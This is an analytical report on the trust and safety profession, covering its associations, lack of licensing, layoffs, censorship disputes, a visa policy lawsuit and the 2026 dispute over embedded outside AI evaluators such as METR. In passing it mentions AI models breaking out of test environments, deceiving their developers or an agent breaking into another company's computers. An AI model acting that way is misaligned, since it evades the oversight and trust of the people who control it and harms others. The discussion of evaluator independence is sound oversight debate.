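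Technology companies provide much of TSPA's money. According to TSPA's *Founding Supporters*, a group of companies made three-year commitments to launch the association and have kept supporting it. Other companies pay their employees' membership fees. Impala, a site that compiles data on non-profits, puts TSPA's 2024 revenue at about $3 million and its spending at $3.3 million, with no funder providing half or more. TSPA could probably survive losing one sponsor, but it would struggle if the whole industry lost interest.

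According to the antitrust policy that TSPA updated in March 2025, neither its members nor the companies that give it money govern the association. TSPA also says that it doesn't try to influence its supporters' trust and safety policies or make anyone follow uniform positions. It has a legal reason for caution, because its events bring together employees of competing companies, and an agreement among them could look like collusion. Members may not even use these events to compare salaries with competitors' staff. The union that Citron and Waldman suggest would have to start elsewhere, since pay would be one of the first things its members wanted to discuss.

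The Trust & Safety Professional Association chooses not to lobby and says it won't ask its members to lobby either. Its antitrust policy lists lobbying among the activities that competitors may lawfully do together, and American tax law lets associations of this type lobby. The choice is understandable because its members work for rival companies and disagree about regulation and encryption. But it means that the field's main professional association doesn't argue for its more than 100,000 workers when legislators write laws about their work.

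### The other bodies

The Integrity Institute is freer to speak because it began with some distance from the companies. People join it as individuals, and some of its founders had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team. It surveys its members on policy questions such as regulation, and in 2026 it filed a court brief against the American government.

The members of the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership are companies rather than individuals, and they fund it. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter were among those that launched it in 2021. Its framework of good practice became the basis for an international standard, ISO/IEC 25389. Under the framework, a company makes five commitments: to consider safety when it develops products, to govern its rules through a clear process, to enforce them, to keep improving and to publish information about what it does.

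The standard deals with process. A company that follows it should be able to show who wrote its bullying rule, how reviewers apply the rule and how it handles their mistakes, but it can still define bullying largely as it likes. When Meta loosened its speech rules in January 2025, the new rules could in principle have met such a standard as well as the old ones did. This neutrality probably helped make an international standard possible, because companies and countries that disagree about speech can all adopt it. The standard therefore doesn't show what the field considers harmful. Citron and Waldman's worry about paperwork also applies, since a company can document every step of a bad policy.

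The Tech Coalition, an alliance of companies against online child sexual exploitation, helps its members warn each other about suspected offenders. ROOST started in February 2025, with backers including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, to build safety tools that small companies can't afford to develop.

These bodies' best-known work on AI is practical. The partnership published advice in 2024 on using AI in trust and safety work. ROOST helped OpenAI with its policy-reading gpt-oss-safeguard models in 2025 and with its classifier for abuse images in 2026. All of this work concerns using AI to find abuse or preventing people from abusing AI. A position on catastrophic risk would have to address different questions, such as whether a company should stop training a model that has broken out of a test environment.

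TSPA's rules leave it little room to answer such a question. The partnership, the Tech Coalition and ROOST have more freedom in principle, but each relies on support or membership from companies that build advanced AI. Taking a strong position on how those companies train their models would mean publicly criticising their own backers. Individuals have been bolder. Sullivan, for example, argues that talk of models distracts from products, and Del Harvey claims that AI safety is the next stage of trust and safety. Both run or chair a professional body, but a leader's opinion on a podcast or a stage doesn't commit the members.

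### A profession without a licence

Nobody needs a licence or a particular degree to work in trust and safety. TSPA's *What We Do* acknowledges that the field has no set career path or shared disciplinary approach, and that "There isn't a playbook". Volunteers have written a curriculum on the field's core concepts and standard practices, but employers don't have to teach it.

The academic side is better established. The field has a peer-reviewed journal, and Stanford scheduled a research conference for computer scientists, lawyers, political scientists and people from industry on October 1 and 2, 2026. It was the fifth in the series, according to Stanford's *The Trust and Safety Research Conference*. Researchers can therefore challenge each other's findings in public, which was hardly possible when companies kept nearly everything confidential.

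A licence would matter most in a dispute with an employer. A structural engineer told to approve an unsafe bridge can answer that she would lose her licence. If a policy manager's boss tells him to drop a rule against slurs, he can argue, comply or resign, but he has no professional code that would also bind his replacement, and TSPA says it has no power to impose one.

A government that licensed moderators would gain influence over what people could say, and some governments would use it against their opponents. Licensing could also exclude the volunteers who look after online communities, whom TSPA counts as part of the field. Trust and safety resembles a profession in having a shared body of knowledge and places to discuss it, but its practitioners lack the independence that lawyers and doctors get from their professions.

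### Fewer jobs

Many trust and safety professionals have had reason to fear for their jobs since 2022. X told Australia's online safety regulator that it had cut its trust and safety engineers from 279 to 55 in the months after Elon Musk's takeover. Platformer describes rolling layoffs at Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies. Companies rarely publish the size of their trust and safety teams, so it is hard to say how many of these jobs the industry has lost.

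Rachel Moran and colleagues at the University of Washington interviewed 20 trust and safety professionals for *The End of Trust and Safety?* (2025). Platformer cites its finding that the layoffs had made an already insecure career more precarious. Twenty interviews can't measure job losses, but they can help explain how people behave when they expect more cuts. The "profit enabler" argument that Jackson quotes comes from this study. People who fear more layoffs have good reason to describe their work in terms of its financial value.

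TrustCon still drew a large crowd to San Francisco from July 20 to 22, 2026, and Magid found that many attendees were now working on AI products. Some companies that sell services to the field see AI as a way for the field to grow. PwC, a consultancy, advertised its presence at the conference by saying that AI agents were pushing trust and safety beyond content and platforms into questions of accountability and governance. This is partly a sales pitch, since PwC would like to advise on those questions, but Harvey's remarks there suggest that some leaders in the field want to move in the same direction.

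### Why so few people spoke up

Casey Newton complained about the field's silence after attending TrustCon in July 2025. By then Meta had created exceptions in its speech rules that allowed more abuse of women, immigrants and transgender people. Newton had hoped attendees would discuss where the industry was going, or even organise to demand better from their employers. He found panels about fake nudes, age checks and automated moderation, and sessions on staff wellbeing. He feared trust and safety would end up like human resources, a department that claims to serve people but mainly protects the company from lawsuits.

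Charlotte Willner, TSPA's executive director, addressed the political situation in her opening speech. She told the audience that norms and institutions they had thought solid had proved fragile, but she named no companies or politicians. Afterwards she told Newton that "the entire point of this industry is that nobody is supposed to see you."

Newton's article drew more responses than almost any other he had published, and he printed many of them in Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025). Some readers agreed with him. Matheus Bevilacqua, who had worked at Uber and Zoom, said people in the field used to ask how they could prevent harm and now ask how little they can do without being fined. But one TrustCon attendee was furious, saying Newton had spoiled one of the few friendly occasions in the hardest year the field had known.

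Several readers said he was blaming the wrong people, because executives had made the decisions he disliked. Others feared they would never work again. Meta, Google and X had all moved their speech policies in a similar direction, so anyone who publicly attacked one might not be hired by the others.

Workers also feared for their safety. Yoel Roth, who had run trust and safety at Twitter, faced harassment after he quit. Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt, wrote that people had lied about Roth, published his private details and driven him from his home. One of Newton's readers described websites that collect information about people who speak out, and said that immigration authorities use it. Masnick thought that trust and safety workers, who assess risk for a living, had judged the risk of speaking out correctly. He also noticed that TrustCon had closed far more sessions to journalists than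 in earlier years, which he thought was reasonable even though he is a journalist himself.

These replies help excuse the silence, but they also confirm it. Chris Roberts, a trust and safety leader writing in a personal capacity, disputed that his colleagues should speak up at all. He was disappointed by the cutbacks too, but said the work can succeed only behind the scenes, where staff interpret difficult cases and argue for users inside the company. If most of his colleagues agree, many people in the field don't want the public role that a constituency requires.

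A constituency needs some public advocates, even if most members prefer to keep quiet. Academics and retired officers often speak about military policy when serving soldiers can't. Trust and safety has a few people like this, including Anika Collier Navaroli and Dave Willner, who spoke more freely after leaving large companies. Alice Goguen Hunsberger, another of Newton's critics, has also been willing to give her name. She was head of trust and safety at Musubi, a moderation company, when she objected that Newton's tone was needlessly hostile and that such articles make people in the field afraid to talk to the press.

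Several people Masnick met at TrustCon told him that Jonathan Haidt's bestselling book *The Anxious Generation* had been a disaster for their work. They thought it had persuaded politicians to keep children off social media altogether, which took effort away from better safety tools and from teaching children to use them. Masnick has long criticised the book himself, so he may have been especially receptive to these complaints. But this is a fairly distinct position on a major public question, and most readers would have learned of it from a journalist who left the speakers anonymous.

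Masnick and Newton also heard different views on regulation. Many people at the conference told Masnick that new laws were turning their work into box-ticking, and they kept mentioning Daphne Keller's article on the subject. One of Newton's correspondents at a large platform thought the EU's Digital Services Act set a minimum that companies couldn't abandon when the politics changed, whereas the idealism that Newton missed had failed.

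### The charge of censorship

Many American conservatives believe that trust and safety teams suppressed lawful speech, most of it conservative. They can point to real decisions. In October 2020 Twitter stopped users from sharing a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop, a decision its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, later called a mistake. Facebook removed claims that Covid-19 was man-made for several months in 2021, then stopped when the possibility of a laboratory leak gained wider attention. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2024 that the Biden administration had pressed Meta to take down Covid posts, including humour and satire, and that he regretted not objecting more openly.

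Several platforms also banned Donald Trump after his supporters attacked the Capitol in January 2021. Even people who thought the ban was justified could worry that a few companies had the power to silence a sitting president. Nobody had elected the people who made these decisions. An analyst at FanBase thought most of that company's team leaned left. If the same was true of the people who made these decisions, their honest mistakes might still affect the right more often.

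Defenders often reply that the First Amendment restrains governments, while private companies may choose what they publish. That answers the legal charge, at least where officials didn't coerce the companies, but a company can use a legal right badly. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues gave a more useful answer in Nature in 2024. They found that Twitter users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag during the 2020 election were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as users who had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. A neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have produced a large gap in suspensions. The study can't establish that Twitter's rules were neutral, and it doesn't excuse the decision about the laptop story.

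### Visas and the workers' past jobs

In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners he considered complicit in censoring Americans. On December 2, his department told consular staff how to apply the idea to H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing ‘censorship’* (Bond, 2025) reports that officers were to search applicants' résumés, LinkedIn profiles and press coverage for work on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or trust and safety. If they found evidence that an applicant had taken part in censoring protected speech in the United States, they were to seek a refusal.

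A department spokesperson said that the president had himself suffered when social media companies locked his accounts, and that he didn't want other Americans to go through the same thing. Hunsberger told Bond she was alarmed that the government was confusing trust and safety with censorship. She said the work includes stopping child sexual abuse material, fraud and sextortion, and that American companies need people who understand the languages and cultures of the criminals who target Americans. Her point is strongest for fraud investigators and child-safety analysts who never made decisions about political speech, but it doesn't answer the complaint about workers who did.

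Later in December the government named five people it had sanctioned under the policy. Poynter (2026) lists Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, along with Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of the German group HateAid. The last four are campaigners or researchers, and none of the five is known for moderating a platform. But the instructions to consular staff also covered ordinary company employees.

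The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued in March 2026. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer argued that the policy didn't punish speech, because the people targeted had worked for or with foreign governments. The coalition's lawyer denied that the five had done such work.

The Integrity Institute supported the coalition with a brief. It argued that foreign trust and safety workers connect a platform with their own country's government, advertisers and civil society, and that restricting their travel weakens the platform, according to *Amicus Briefs Say Trump Immigration Policy Chills Researchers’ Speech* (Bhatti and Muchhal, 2026). Bhatti and Muchhal had worked as externs at the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition. The brief is still good evidence that trust and safety professionals have a public role, because a body made up of them openly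 opposed a government policy, but it concerned visas rather than AI risk.

On July 14, 2026, Judge James Boasberg blocked the policy while the case continues, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026). He found that it probably violated the First Amendment by discriminating based on viewpoint. He wrote, as quoted by Masnick in *trust & safety*, that the December instructions described "the ordinary work" of researchers, fact checkers, platform employees and others, which is very different from a foreign government threatening people with arrest. The coalition has asked the court to clarify its order and is waiting for an answer, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

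Much of the judge's reasoning rested on researchers' rights to publish, advocate and work together. Trust and safety staff gained protection from a case that another group had brought, and that protection may not extend to a reviewer who has only enforced a company's rules and has not published or petitioned.

### "Trust & Safety 2.0"

In September 2026 the field's name became a term of attack in the dispute over AI safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company with access much like an employee's. He gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) quotes him describing the evaluators' job as checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess the alignment of its models and training. Sam Altman made a similar promise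 for OpenAI. *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing* (Nolan 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that the industry needed no new regulation.

David Sacks, President Trump's former "AI czar", attacked the evaluators on X on September 18. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still called him Trump's top adviser on AI. In *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* (Sacks, 2026), he wrote that social media companies had created trust and safety teams during earlier panics over Russia and Covid to censor conservatives and dissidents. Now, he said, the plan was to put "unfireable EA [effective altruism] minders" inside every AI company. He predicted that whenever these people didn't get their way, they would tell the press that the company was endangering humanity.

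*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks preferred product liability, under which people can sue over harm, to a system in which someone has to approve a model first. Sacks got some of the history wrong, since eBay was using the phrase "trust and safety" long before the Russia investigation or the pandemic.

Three days later the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, drew the same parallel in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It describes a network of companies, donors, journalists and safety groups that create alarm about AI and then offer themselves as its referees. One of its examples is Aviv Ovadya, who advised an OpenAI programme on public participation in setting rules for AI. In 2021 he had suggested alternatives to banning Trump from Facebook or fully restoring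 his account, such as delaying his posts for a week or making readers answer questions before seeing content that broke the rules. The foundation considers these measures political censorship.

The parallel links groups that mostly keep apart. Many trust and safety professionals have no connection with effective altruism, and METR's evaluators don't handle reports of bullying. But these differences may matter little to someone who mainly wants companies to build faster, because all these people sometimes tell a company to stop. Marc Andreessen, an investor and Meta board member, had already grouped them in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where he listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names of a single campaign against technology.

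The comparison is also politically useful because conservatives who had never heard of METR already had strong feelings about the people who banned Trump. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes attacks on the movement as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit wider worry about AI before it leads to new laws. The attacks may not have worked, since 63 percent of Americans in a recent Politico poll thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But trust and safety professionals who have never thought about that risk, such as fraud investigators, can now find their job title used as an insult in arguments about it.

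### How far the parallel holds

An evaluator and a trust and safety professional examine different things. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him write an article claiming that Covid came from a laboratory. Trust and safety staff may have helped write the rule on whether the chatbot should assist, and they can warn or ban him if he breaks it. An embedded evaluator has no power over his account or his article, but might check whether the company tested the model as it had promised, or whether the model deceives its developers.

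The claim that evaluators are "unfireable" is also doubtful. Gyges, who wants stronger oversight, argues that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. In October, Anthropic announced a voluntary commitment under which it could require narrow redactions to METR's reports but could not veto them. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

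Sacks has a point about influence through the press. Under the new arrangement, an outside evaluator who can publish a damaging report has a kind of power even without a vote on the company's decisions. Most trust and safety staff have never had that power, because they work for the company and usually can't publish anything without its permission.

It is also fair to question the evaluators' independence. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says that he joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from the leading AI companies. It also acknowledges, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. Sacks worries that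 such people will control the companies, and Gyges that they are too close to the companies to restrain them.

Political bias matters more for some of the evaluators' work than for the rest. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left. That would matter little when an evaluator checks whether an AI agent broke into another company's computers, since a conservative should read the logs the same way. It could matter a good deal if the evaluator had to decide whether a model's answers about abortion or immigration were aligned. The foundation is right that whoever defines "aligned" may influence what these systems tell people.

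Social media's old disputes are more likely to reappear in AI companies' usage policies and instructions for training models than in METR's work. The jobs that Dave Willner and Colleen Mearn took at AI companies are much closer to the work Sacks was complaining about. If an AI company suppressed conservative opinions, an evaluator with access to its internal records might be one of the few outsiders able to find out.
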